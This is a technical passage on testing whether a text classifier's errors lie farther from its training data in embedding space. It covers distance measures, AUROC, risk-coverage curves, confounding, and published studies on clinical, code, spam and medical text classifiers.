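*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses distance to the nearest training items to study classifiers that look for security flaws in program code. The paper's reason is that such data form many separate clusters, by type of flaw, project and style of repair, which a single centroid would describe poorly. The same reasoning applies to negative reviews that split into complaints about broken goods and complaints about late deliveries. A complaint about a late delivery is close to others in its group but some way from the centroid of all negative reviews.

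The distance depends on the choice of k. Suppose the five training texts nearest to a new text lie at distances 0.01, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35. With k = 1, the new text's distance is 0.01, because it almost repeats one training text. With k = 5, its distance is 0.35 by the standard version, which uses the fifth-nearest text, and 0.26 by the average of all five. A small k makes the result depend on single odd or duplicated texts. If k is larger than the number of training texts in a small cluster, every text in that cluster seems far from the training data. The study of program code tried eight values of k from 1 to 100.

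Nearest-neighbour distance assumes no shape for the data, but computing it for a new text requires all the training vectors. Bolluyt and Comaniciu note that this can take a lot of computing resources with large data sets. The table gives the storage needed for 100,000 training texts, ten classes and 768 dimensions.

| Distance | Numbers to store | Training labels needed | Assumption about the data |
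|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to training centroid | 768 | No | All texts form one cluster |
| Cosine to nearest class centroid | 7,680 | Yes | One cluster per class, equally wide in all directions |
| Mahalanobis | About 598,000 | Yes | One bell curve per class, all of the same shape |
| Relative Mahalanobis | About 1.19 million | Yes | The same, plus one bell curve for all the data |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.8 million | No | No fixed shape |

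The nearest-neighbour method takes about 307 megabytes at four bytes per number, which a laptop can hold. The memory and computation it needs are more noticeable in a system that compares every incoming text with millions of training texts.

For every distance in the table, the baseline should come from in-distribution texts that the classifier did not train on. A training text is its own nearest neighbour at distance 0, and it also helped determine the centroids and the covariance matrix. A fine-tuned classifier has also adjusted its representations to fit the training texts. A baseline computed from training texts can therefore make ordinary new texts seem unusually far from the training data.

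## Testing whether misclassified items lie farther away

To test the hypothesis, a researcher needs a trained classifier, its training texts and a held-out set of labelled texts from the same source that were not used in training. The calculation is short, but it is easy to make mistakes that create a difference in distance when distance does not predict errors, or that hide a real difference.

### The procedure

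1. Freeze the classifier. Further training would change which texts it gets wrong, and would also move the representations if they come from its own layers.
2. Compute the training centroid from the training texts alone, along with anything else the chosen distance needs, such as class centroids or a covariance matrix.
3. Run the classifier on the held-out texts. For each one, record the predicted label, the confidence and the distance, as well as the text's source and length.
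4. Split the held-out texts into errors and correct predictions.
5. Compare the distances of the two groups.
6. Compare how well distance and confidence rank the same texts.

In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) took representations from the layer before the output and fitted Mahalanobis distance and several related measures to the training texts. They then used a separate validation set to tune scores that mix distance with confidence, and scored the test texts last. The layer, formula and number of neighbours should also be chosen on the validation set, because a researcher who tries many versions on the test set and reports the best one is partly selecting for luck.

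They also trained most of their classifiers five times from different random starting points. A single run can be misleading, especially with little data. On each of five sets of 190 to 557 texts about depression and anxiety, their score for the usefulness of Mahalanobis distance had a standard deviation across runs larger than its average.

### Why training texts make a poor yardstick

Training texts are plentiful and already labeled, but they are a poor choice for this comparison because the classifier has fitted its layers to them.

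Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how tightly training and test images cluster by class in image classifiers. They divided the scatter of images around their class centroids by the scatter of the centroids around their own average. For training images, this ratio usually fell towards zero late in training, a pattern called neural collapse, in which each class shrinks almost to a single point. Test images didn't collapse. Larger training sets narrowed the difference, with weaker collapse on the training images and tighter clusters on the test images, so the difference may be largest for classifiers with few training examples.

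Pooling training texts with held-out texts can make distance seem to predict errors when it doesn't. Suppose training texts lie on average 0.05 from the nearest class centroid, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Held-out texts lie on average 0.12 away, with a standard deviation of 0.05, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly, so distance doesn't help find errors among them. A researcher pools 1,000 held-out texts, 100 of them errors, with 9,000 training texts that the classifier labels correctly. Every error is then a held-out text, but ten in eleven correct predictions are training texts, so a random error lies farther out than a random correct prediction about 87% of the time. Similarly, a cut-off that only 5% of the training texts exceed would flag about 77% of the held-out texts, whether or not they are errors.

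If labelled texts are too scarce to hold any out, a researcher can split the training set into five parts, train five classifiers on four parts each, and score each part with the classifier that did not train on it. Each classifier has its own representation, so the researcher must compare errors with correct predictions within each part. These problems are much smaller with a frozen encoder, because the training texts affect the distances only through the centroid, and each text contributes very little to that average.

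### The Mann-Whitney test and AUROC

A few unusual texts that lie very far from the training data can shift the average distance of a whole group. The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, avoids this by using only the order of the distances. It pairs every misclassified item with every correctly classified one and counts the pairs in which the misclassified item lies farther away. Ties count as half, and the total is called U.

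Suppose three errors have distances 0.41, 0.33 and 0.28, and five correct predictions have distances 0.36, 0.30, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.19. The first error is farther out than all five correct predictions, the second than four and the third than three, so U is 12 out of a possible 15. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUROC:

AUROC = U / (n_e × n_c) = 12 / (3 × 5) = 0.80,

where n_e is the number of errors and n_c the number of correct predictions. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that the two quantities are equivalent, according to *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to evaluating diagnostic tests.

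AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Each possible cut-off flags some share of the errors and some share of the correct predictions. A cut-off of 0.32, for instance, flags two of the three errors and one of the five correct predictions. The curve plots the first share against the second for every cut-off, and the AUROC is the area under it.

The p-value is the probability of getting a U at least as extreme as the observed one if errors and correct predictions had the same distribution of distances. In the small example, there are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight texts are the errors. Seven of them give a U of 12 or more and seven give an equally extreme U of 3 or less, so the p-value is 14/56, or 0.25. For larger samples, the p-value is calculated by treating U as normally distributed with mean n_e n_c / 2 and standard deviation √(n_e n_c (n_e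 + n_c + 1) / 12).

An AUROC of 0.80 is not significant here because eight texts are too few. With many texts, even a small difference can be significant. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, recommends reporting a measure of effect size alongside every p-value. The AUROC is one such measure, also called the "probability of superiority". Cliff's delta, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1, gives the same information on a scale where zero means no difference. Peres gives a common set of labels, in which an AUROC is small from 0.56, medium from 0.64 and large from 0.71, and warns that these labels don't show whether a difference matters in practice.

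The AUROC can also fail to show a real pattern. If half the errors are ambiguous texts close to the training centroid and the other half are unfamiliar texts far from it, the AUROC can be 0.5 even though errors are common at both extremes. The Mann-Whitney p-value is also hard to interpret in this case, because its formula assumes that the two groups have the same distribution when there is no effect. The Brunner-Munzel test doesn't make that assumption, but it would not detect the pattern either, because it only tests whether errors tend to lie farther out. The simplest way to check for such a pattern is to sort the held-out texts by distance, divide them into ten equal groups and compare the groups' error rates.

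### A significant difference that finds few errors

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 held-out texts, a tenth as many as in the earlier made-up case, and gets 100 wrong. The errors have a mean distance of 0.32 and the correct predictions a mean of 0.30, and both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.08. The standard error of the difference is

0.08 × √(1/100 + 1/900) = 0.0084,

so the difference of 0.02 is about 2.4 standard errors, and its p-value is about 0.02. The Mann-Whitney test gives nearly the same p-value. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the errors lie significantly farther out.

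The two curves are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, though, and the AUROC is about 0.57. The 100 farthest texts contain about 14 errors and the 100 nearest contain about 7, while 100 random texts would contain 10.

With 200 texts and 20 errors, the same distributions would give a p-value of about 0.3. With 10,000 texts, it would be far below one in a million, because the p-value depends mostly on how much data the researcher collected. The AUROC would be about 0.57 in both cases, since it measures how well the distance separates the classifier's errors from its correct predictions, regardless of sample size.

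Even the AUROC of 0.57 is uncertain. With 100 errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to 0.63, and with only 50 errors among 1,000 texts it would be wider. Adding more correct predictions can't make up for having too few errors. Trying many distances makes the result even less reliable. If a researcher tested 20 unrelated distances with no predictive value on these 1,000 texts, the best of them would have an AUROC of about 0.56 on average.

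### Risk and coverage

A classifier can withhold its least trustworthy predictions, for example by passing them to a person. The AUROC doesn't show directly how many errors would remain, but a risk-coverage curve does. To draw one from distances, sort the predictions from nearest to farthest and accept them in that order. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted so far, and selective risk is the error rate among them. In the example of 1,000 texts, the curve passes through these points:

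| Coverage | Errors left, withholding by distance | Errors left, withholding at random | Errors left, withholding perfectly | Selective risk, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 90% | 86 | 90 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 41 | 50 | 0 | 8.2% |

Withholding half of all predictions lowers the error rate by less than two percentage points.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Random withholding leaves the error rate unchanged on average, so its area equals the classifier's overall error rate r. Perfect withholding removes every error first. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) derives the area for that case as approximately

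r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

For r = 0.10 this is 0.005. The area for distance in the example is about 0.081.

Raw areas are hard to compare between classifiers. As *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out, an area of 0.05 can mean perfect ordering for one classifier and random ordering for another. By the formula above, it is the perfect result for a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time and the random result for one that is wrong 5% of the time. Normalising removes most of the problem:

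normalised area = (random − observed) / (random − perfect) = (0.100 − 0.081) / (0.100 − 0.005) ≈ 0.20.

Zero means the score does no better than random withholding, one means perfect withholding, and a negative value means it does worse than random. Vazhentsev and colleagues used this scale but counted only the part of the curve where the classifier withholds at most half of its predictions, because few users can withhold more in practice. They got −0.06 for Mahalanobis distance on diagnoses from outpatient visits, where confidence scored 0.40. Some papers reverse the scale. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, zero is perfect and one is random, so the value of 0.20 above would appear as 0.80.

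Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the area under the risk–coverage curve depends too heavily on the few errors with the most trusted scores. If the nearest of 1,000 texts is an error, selective risk starts at 100% and falls slowly as coverage grows. That error adds almost eleven times as much to the area as an error halfway down the list. On a set of small photographs, they found that one confidence score had a better area than its rival despite lower accuracy and poorer ranking. The cause was a few trusted errors on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A mislabelled test text near the centroid could distort a test of distance in the same way.

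Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all texts, instead of by the number of accepted texts. This quantity, the generalised risk, is 8.6% at 90% coverage in the example and 4.1% at 50%. An error at the top of the list then counts only twice as much as one halfway down. The area under the new curve also has a simple relation to the AUROC and the accuracy a:

area = (1 − AUROC) × a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

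With an AUROC of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.9, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve is 0.0437. It would be 0.05 if items were withheld at random and 0.005 if they were withheld perfectly. On a scale where random withholding scores 0 and perfect withholding scores 1, the result is 0.14. This equals Cliff's delta, 2 × 0.57 − 1, and the two are algebraically identical when every error counts the same.

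The prediction rejection ratio from *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) is calculated differently but gives the same number. It assumes that a person correctly labels every prediction the classifier withholds, so the overall error rate falls steadily even under random withholding. The ratio is the extra reduction a score achieves over random withholding, divided by the extra reduction a perfect score would achieve. Values of 0.14 in one paper and 0.20 in another may therefore describe the same classifier and the same distances.

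Results can also depend on how software handles texts with equal scores. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one widely available program accepts tied items one by one in arbitrary order, which adds noise to the curve. Accepting all tied items at once removes this noise. Ties are common in confidence scores because many predictions round to 1, and they occur in distances when a data set contains duplicate texts.

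### Comparing distance with confidence

The last step is to test whether distance ranks errors better than the classifier's own confidence does. Low confidence should indicate an error, so the score is one minus the confidence. In the film-review experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.82. If confidence did as well in the constructed example and the scores were bell-shaped, the 100 least confident predictions would contain about 41 errors, compared with 14 among the 100 most distant.

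When the two AUROCs are closer, the difference between them needs its own confidence interval, and both scores should come from the same texts. The bootstrap is a convenient way to get this interval. It draws a new set of texts at random from the held-out set, allowing repeats, then computes both AUROCs on that set and records the difference. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the difference varies.

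*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) compares two hearing tests on the same set of about 5,000 ears of newborn babies. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.629 and 0.601. The difference had a standard error of 0.021 and a 95% interval from −0.069 to 0.012, so the data did not show that either test was better. If the two areas had come from separate groups of babies, the standard error would have been about 0.037. Pairing also removes much of the noise when two scores are compared on the same texts, because the same texts are hard or easy for both.

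Janes and colleagues resampled babies instead of ears because a baby's two ears are not independent. Likewise, sentences should be resampled by document and reviews by author, or the confidence interval will be too narrow.

### When the source explains the difference

A data set often combines texts from several sources. For example, a held-out set might contain 800 texts from one source and 200 from another. Both the error rate and the typical distance from the training data can differ between sources.

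| | Texts | Error rate | Errors | Correct predictions | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 800 | 5% | 40 | 760 | 0.25 |
| Source 2 | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 | 0.45 |

Within each source, errors and correct predictions have the same distribution of distances. The average distance of all errors is

(40 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.45) / 100 = 0.37,

and the average for correct predictions is

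(760 × 0.25 + 140 × 0.45) / 900 = 0.28.

If the distances of the two sources don't overlap, the pooled AUROC is about 0.72, which is large by the labels in Peres's article. But distance doesn't predict errors within either source. It only identifies a text's source, which is usually already recorded.

Whether this counts as success depends on the purpose. A user who doesn't know the source of each text could still benefit from checking the farthest ones, since the 200 farthest texts contain 60 errors and 200 random texts would contain 20. But the result doesn't support the item form of the hypothesis among texts from one source. It also wouldn't hold if a new distant source turned out to be easy to classify, as Yelp reviews were for a classifier of film-review sentences.

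Pooling can also hide a signal. Two sources of equal size might have the same error rate but average distances of 0.25 and 0.45 for correct predictions, with errors in each lying one standard deviation, 0.05, farther out. The AUROC is 0.76 within each source but only about 0.63 when they are pooled, because many errors from the near source lie closer to the training data than correct predictions from the far one. Janes and colleagues show both effects with a simulated medical marker measured at two centres. Pooling overstated the marker's performance when the share of sick patients differed between the centres and understated it when the share was the same.

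Their remedy is to compare each case only with controls from the same group. For classifier errors it works as follows:

1. For each error, take the correct predictions from the same source.
2. Find the share of them that lie closer to the centroid than the error does.
3. Average these shares over all errors.

The result is an adjusted AUROC, the chance that an error lies farther from the training data than a correct prediction from the same source does. It is 0.5 in the table's example.

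### Class and text length

Distance may also look predictive just because it picks out texts of rare classes, which tend to lie far from the training centroid and can be harder to classify. In *Optimised knowledge distillation for efficient social media emotion recognition*, Hussain, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort social media texts into five emotions. It was right on 75% of neutral texts but only 14% of texts expressing surprise, a rare class.

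Items should be grouped by predicted class, because the correct class is unknown when a classifier is in use. Grouping by correct class could also discard a useful signal. A text that expresses surprise but is classified as "neutral" may well lie farther from the training data than texts that really are neutral, and a user could act on that difference.

Text length can affect both sides of the comparison. Under mean pooling, short texts scatter more widely around the centroid, and they also give a classifier less to go on. Hussain and colleagues report the following error rates by length, counted in tokens:

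| Length in tokens | Twitter posts | Other social media texts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 25.1% | 18.7% |
| 20–50 | 12.3% | 14.2% |
| 50–100 | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Over 100 | 28.4% | 31.2% |

These numbers can't all be right. The paper also reports that DistilBERT was 97.35% accurate on the Twitter posts, an overall error rate of 2.65%, which is impossible if the error rate in every band was above 12%. On the other texts, DistilBERT's overall error rate was 32.25%, which is also impossible because it is higher than the rate in any band. The table is therefore a reason to check length in one's own data, but weak evidence about how much it matters.

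The U-shape is still plausible. A very short text may lack the words that determine its label. The models read at most 128 tokens, so the end of a longer text affects neither its predicted label nor its distance. If errors do concentrate among very short and very long texts, length can push the comparison in opposite directions, because misclassified short texts would tend to lie far from the training data and misclassified long ones close to it. Comparing texts within the same length band removes most of both effects.

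Grouping texts by source, predicted class and length all at once can leave too few errors in each group. Two sources, two predicted classes and four length bands make 16 groups, so 100 errors leave about six in each. Janes and colleagues describe a way around this. They fitted a linear model that predicts a hearing test's reading from a baby's age and sex, using only ears with normal hearing, and then judged each impaired ear by how far its reading departed from the prediction. A researcher can do the same with texts by fitting a model to the correct predictions only, using source, predicted class and length to predict distance, and then testing whether errors lie farther out than the model predicts.

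The same model can also include the classifier's confidence as a predictor. If errors still lie farther from the training data than correct predictions of similar confidence, distance provides information about errors that confidence doesn't.

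## What studies of text classifiers have measured

Studies that try to detect a text classifier's errors usually compare their scores with the classifier's own confidence, a baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel established. Besides film reviews, they tested it on three small, simple classifiers: one that sorted messages from online discussion groups by subject and two that sorted news stories.

| Texts | Classes | Error rate | AUROC of confidence | Average precision of confidence |
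|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion-group messages | 15 | 7.3% | 0.89 | 42% |
| News stories | 6 | 2.5% | 0.89 | 35% |
| News stories | 40 | 7.6% | 0.91 | 45% |

Average precision here measures how well sorting predictions from least to most confident puts the errors first. A random order would score about the same as the error rate, so confidence did far better than chance. On tasks like these, distance would need an AUROC above about 0.9 to replace confidence, although a less accurate distance measure could still help when combined with it.

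The evidence on distance is less direct, because few published studies seem to have compared the cosine distance to the training centroid for misclassified and correctly classified texts. A study of clinical notes comes closest to doing this. Other studies measure the distance to the nearest class centroid or the nearest training item, use program code instead of prose, or compare explanations of predictions instead of representations.

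### Average similarity to the training texts

Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, fine-tuned BERT-type models on clinic notes about patients with epilepsy. One task was to classify each patient as seizure-free, still having seizures, or unclassifiable from the note. The training set held 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. The test notes came from the same health system: 300 by epilepsy specialists, 100 by other neurologists and 100 by clinicians outside neurology.

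For each test note, the researchers computed the cosine similarity to every training note with a pretrained sentence encoder, then averaged the 700 values. This average ranks the notes exactly as cosine distance to the training centroid does, provided that the training vectors have length 1 before averaging. If v is the test note's vector and c is the centroid of the N training vectors v_i, then

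(1/N) Σ_i cos(v, v_i) = (v · c) / |v| = |c| cos(v, c).

Since |c| is the same for every test note, a lower average similarity always means a greater distance from the centroid.

Xie and colleagues then used the Mann-Whitney test to compare the notes the classifier labelled correctly with those it got wrong. They did this separately for the key sentences, which describe the patient's seizures, and for the surrounding text. They repeated the comparison with Levenshtein similarity, which depends on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions are needed to turn one text into another. The table gives the p-values.

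| Part of the note | Cosine similarity | Levenshtein similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | Not significant | 0.012 |
| Surrounding text | 0.000001 | 0.00000003 |

In the three significant comparisons, the misclassified notes were less similar to the training notes. This supports the group form of the hypothesis, at least for the surrounding text.

The paper gives no effect size, but it can be roughly estimated. The classifier's accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on notes by other neurologists than on the specialists' notes, and another 12 points lower on notes by clinicians outside neurology. If it labelled 85% of the specialists' notes correctly, it made 45, 32 and 44 errors on the three sets, or 121 on all 500 notes. A p-value of one in a million would then correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65. The researchers also ran their models with five random seeds, and they don't state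 whether each note entered the test once or five times. If it was five times, the same p-value would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.57.

The result is harder to interpret because different kinds of clinicians wrote the notes. The surrounding text was least similar to the training notes when written by clinicians outside neurology and most similar when written by epilepsy specialists, and the classifier's accuracy increased in the same order. In the example with 121 errors, a score based only on the author's field would have an AUROC of about 0.66, as high as the estimate for cosine similarity. The similarities of the three groups presumably overlap, so cosine similarity can't identify the author's field perfectly, but differences between authors could still explain much of the result. Xie and colleagues don't compare errors only with correct predictions on notes by the same kind of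 author, which would show how much.

In two other tasks, the models had to find the passage that stated how often a patient had seizures or when the last one happened. Cosine similarity showed the opposite pattern there, differing significantly between successes and failures for the key sentences (p = 0.000006) but not for the surrounding text. Whether a distance appears to predict errors can therefore depend on which part of a text the researcher turns into a vector.

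*Classifier Data Quality* (2021) also relates centroid distances to errors. It scores each text by how close it is to the centroid of its own class relative to the centroids of the other classes, using Euclidean, cosine or Mahalanobis distance. When the Mahalanobis formula used correlations instead of covariances, the scores more closely matched where a simple classifier's errors were concentrated. Computing the score requires the text's correct label, so the score can identify texts that are hard to classify in a labelled data set but can't flag errors on new texts.

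### Error rates from near to far

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* gives error rates at different distances, though for program code instead of prose. Its data are 8,065 pairs of C or C++ functions, each made up of a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. The researchers fine-tuned CodeBERT, a language model for code, to tell the two apart, and tested it on 845 pairs (1,690 functions). The task is hard because the two versions often differ by only a few symbols. The model was right 61.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

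The distance was the cosine distance to the single nearest training function. The vectors came from the third of the model's twelve layers, and the researchers first applied whitening, which centres the vectors and gives every direction the same variance. Sorting the test functions by this distance gave the following accuracies:

| Test functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest 10% | 83.4% |
| Nearest 30% | 71.6% |
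| Farthest 40% | 53.4% |
| Farthest 10% | 47.9% |

Accuracy was more than 35 percentage points lower on the tenth of functions farthest from the training data than on the nearest tenth, but distance had an AUROC of only 0.593 for ranking individual errors. The farthest 169 functions contained about 88 errors, compared with about 28 among the nearest 169 and 65 in a random batch of that size. Because the model made about 650 errors in all, checking the farthest tenth would find only about 14% of them. The remaining errors were at distances where correct predictions were also common.

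Part of the fall in accuracy comes from mixing different kinds of test data. About 47% of the test pairs came from the same distribution as the training data. The others involved a type of repair, a software project or a time period that was absent from training, and they were farther from the training data on average. Accuracy was 51.7% on functions from new projects and 57.4% on functions with flaws disclosed in the later period, although the latter were farther from the training data. The paper doesn't report an AUROC within each kind of test data, so it is unclear how well distance would rank errors if all the functions came from one source.

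The study also tests whether CodeBERT distances can predict the errors of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which the researchers had fine-tuned separately. The larger model's accuracy fell from 68.0% on the nearest tenth of examples to 53.9% on the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78. Distance ranked the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.556. The researchers conclude that distance and confidence carry complementary information. This evidence is incomplete, because the study doesn't directly compare the two as ways of ranking errors. Confidence could still rank errors well within each tenth even though its average barely changes.

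The study also tested distances to each class separately. Repaired functions that the model wrongly classified as vulnerable tended to lie closer to the centroid of the vulnerable class, relative to the centroid of the repaired class, than those it classified correctly. This relative distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.609, and a similar measure based on the ten nearest training functions of each class reached 0.636. The share of false alarms rose from 9.4% in the tenth of repaired functions relatively farthest from the vulnerable class to 58.8% in the tenth relatively closest to it. Both AUROCs are slightly higher than the 0.593 for plain distance, but they aren't strictly comparable with it because they cover only one kind of error.

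### Distance between explanations

Comparing a text with correct examples of its predicted class gave much stronger results in a study of spam. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X-MAP*, used one data set of text messages and another of phishing emails. They trained three standard classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes) on TF-IDF values for 7,000 word features and 3,000 phrases, plus 17 other features, such as the number of digits. They then compared explanations of the predictions instead of the representations themselves:

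1. A method called SHAP calculates how much each feature pushed a message towards or away from the label "spam". For logistic regression, this is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its value in the message and its average value.
2. The method keeps the most important features and groups them into ten topics.
3. Each message gets a topic profile, the share of its explanation that each topic accounts for.
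4. The method averages these profiles over correctly classified spam and, separately, over correctly classified legitimate messages.
5. A message's score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its own profile and the average profile for its predicted class. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ.

Words that the classifier ignores have no effect on this score, however unusual they are.

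For logistic regression on the text messages, correctly identified spam had an average divergence of 0.21 from the spam profile, and legitimate messages wrongly labelled as spam averaged 0.55. The standard deviation was 0.14 in both groups, so the averages were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Among messages labelled as legitimate, the averages were 0.05 for correct predictions and 0.12 for errors, about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as a divergence at least twice as large for misclassified messages, but the support vector machine's "legitimate" predictions averaged 0.11 when correct and 0.19 when wrong, which is less than twice as large.

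The score still did not replace confidence. The paper tests eight versions of it. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.976 on logistic regression's spam predictions, which was higher than the detectors based on the classifier's output probabilities. Those detectors did better in the other comparisons, such as these on the text messages:

| Classifier and predicted label | Best version of the divergence score | Output probabilities |
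|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, spam | 0.957 | 0.973 |
| Support vector machine, legitimate | 0.803 | 0.903 |
| Naive Bayes, spam | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| Naive Bayes, legitimate | 0.728 | 0.864 |

Picking the best of eight versions on the test results also favours the divergence score, so the gaps in practice may be larger.

Zhang and colleagues don't state whether they computed the average profiles from the training half of the data or from the messages they were scoring. If they used the scored messages, each correct message slightly influenced the average it was compared with. That alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.21 against 0.55, but the features and topics would also have come from the test messages, which could make the AUROCs too high. The researchers also balanced the classes with extra messages generated by a language model, which may be easier to classify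 than real ones.

The profile describes only messages that the classifier labelled correctly, so it is not an average of the training data. When the classifier labels a legitimate message as spam, a large divergence shows that the message's explanation is unlike that of real spam. The message may still be close to many legitimate training messages.

### Distance against confidence

Vazhentsev and colleagues made the most extensive comparison on text, using medical texts. They scored Mahalanobis distance and confidence by the normalised area under the risk-coverage curve, up to the point where the classifier withholds half of its predictions. A score of zero means random withholding and one means perfect withholding.

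The largest tasks were predicting from hospital records whether a patient would die, and choosing among 363 diagnoses for outpatient visits. Five smaller tasks used Russian texts to detect depression or anxiety. The table also includes a hybrid of Mahalanobis distance and confidence. The numbers after "±" are standard deviations over five training runs, except for outpatient visits, where the researchers trained only one model.

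| Task | Records | Accuracy | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 260,195 | 84% | 0.38 ± 0.01 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.01 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 9.0 million | 72% | 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.40 |
| Depression, essays | 557 | 81% | 0.53 ± 0.13 | 0.10 ± 0.11 | 0.50 ± 0.15 |
| Depression, social media | 224 | 61% | 0.01 ± 0.19 | 0.03 ± 0.10 | −0.03 ± 0.16 |
| Anxiety, letters | 202 | 57% | 0.02 ± 0.11 | 0.11 ± 0.16 | 0.04 ± 0.17 |
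| Anxiety, picture descriptions | 190 | 57% | −0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.11 ± 0.17 | −0.16 ± 0.28 |
| Anxiety, comments on the pandemic | 413 | 56% | 0.16 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.14 | 0.05 ± 0.22 |

The outpatient task is the clearest evidence against distance because it has by far the most data. Confidence was useful there, but withholding predictions for the farthest visits was slightly worse than withholding them at random. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe Mahalanobis distance as marginally better than random on this task, but the value in their table is negative. On the depression essays, distance was slightly better than random and confidence was much better. Over the full curve, which covers every share of predictions the classifier might withhold, distance fell to −0.18 on the essays while confidence rose to 0.62.

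Distance and confidence nearly tie on the mortality task, but this is weak evidence because the confidence figure is doubtful. The researchers also tested entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. With only two classes, entropy always rises as confidence falls, so entropy and confidence must rank the predictions in the same order and get the same result. They do on all five mental-health tasks, but on mortality confidence has 0.38 and entropy has −0.27, so at least one of these figures can't follow from the formulas in the paper.

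Distance had a higher average score than confidence on the letters and the picture descriptions. Both classifiers were right only 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On the picture descriptions, distance led mainly because confidence scored −0.29, which means that the classifier tended to be wrong more often where it was more confident. Distance scored only 0.11 on each task, less than its spread across training runs, and that spread probably leaves out the chance variation in which few texts were in the test set. Results on data sets this small can't show that distance is generally better for anxiety texts or for weak classifiers.

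The result also depends on the distance formula, so a poor result for one formula doesn't rule out the others. Robust density estimation is a variant of Mahalanobis distance that first compresses the representations, then estimates the spread of each class in a way that limits the effect of outliers. It scored 0.55 on the depression essays, compared with 0.10 for the standard formula and 0.53 for confidence. On mortality it scored 0.45, above both the standard formula and confidence. On outpatient visits it scored 0.17, the best result for any distance-type score on that task but less than half the score for confidence.

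Distance did best on a task where each text can have several labels. The classifier assigned up to 50 diagnosis codes to a hospital record, and the average record had five. The researchers used a similar normalised score, but based it on F1, which balances the share of assigned codes that are correct against the share of correct codes that the classifier finds. When the classifier withheld its predictions for up to half the records, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.26 and confidence scored 0.25. Over the full curve, distance scored 0.24 and confidence 0.10, probably because a single confidence value summarises 50 separate decisions poorly. Most studies of error detection address a different problem, since here the classifier can get a record partly right.

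Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, found a small advantage for distance on an ordinary two-class task. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT to label sentences as simple or complex, using texts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian that people had graded for difficulty. They trained five classifiers and tested each on a different fifth of the data. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they tested an isolation forest, which splits the training data at random many times and treats a text as unusual if few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. These are the AUROCs for ranking errors:

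| Language | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The AUROCs had standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.12 across the five test parts, so the higher scores for Mahalanobis distance in Arabic and English could easily be due to chance. The difference in Russian is larger. Confidence also ranked errors much worse here than in the subject classifiers of Hendrycks and Gimpel, so distance had a lower score to beat.

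A third distance-type score, the local outlier factor, compares how densely the training texts lie around a new text with how densely they lie around its neighbours. Its AUROC was 0.58 in Arabic and 0.55 in English, barely better than guessing. Scores meant to measure how unusual a text is can therefore perform very differently on the same classifier.

In English, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than confidence but was worse for choosing which predictions to withhold. When the classifier withheld 15% of its predictions, F1 on the rest rose by 4.3 percentage points using confidence and 3.1 points using distance. In Russian, the gains were 4.6 points for confidence and 5.3 points for distance. Across the in-domain data, withholding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85, though the starting value is a little uncertain because the average in the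 paper's table of results is 0.83.

### Combining distance with confidence

If distance and confidence detect different errors, a score that uses both should do better than either. Vazhentsev and co-authors have studied this since 2022. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Uncertainty estimation of transformer predictions for misclassification detection* (Vazhentsev et al., 2022) found that running a classifier several times with random units switched off, or training several classifiers, improved the detection of errors. The 2025 study of medical texts cites the same paper for a more limited result, that distance scores help with withholding predictions in some cases.

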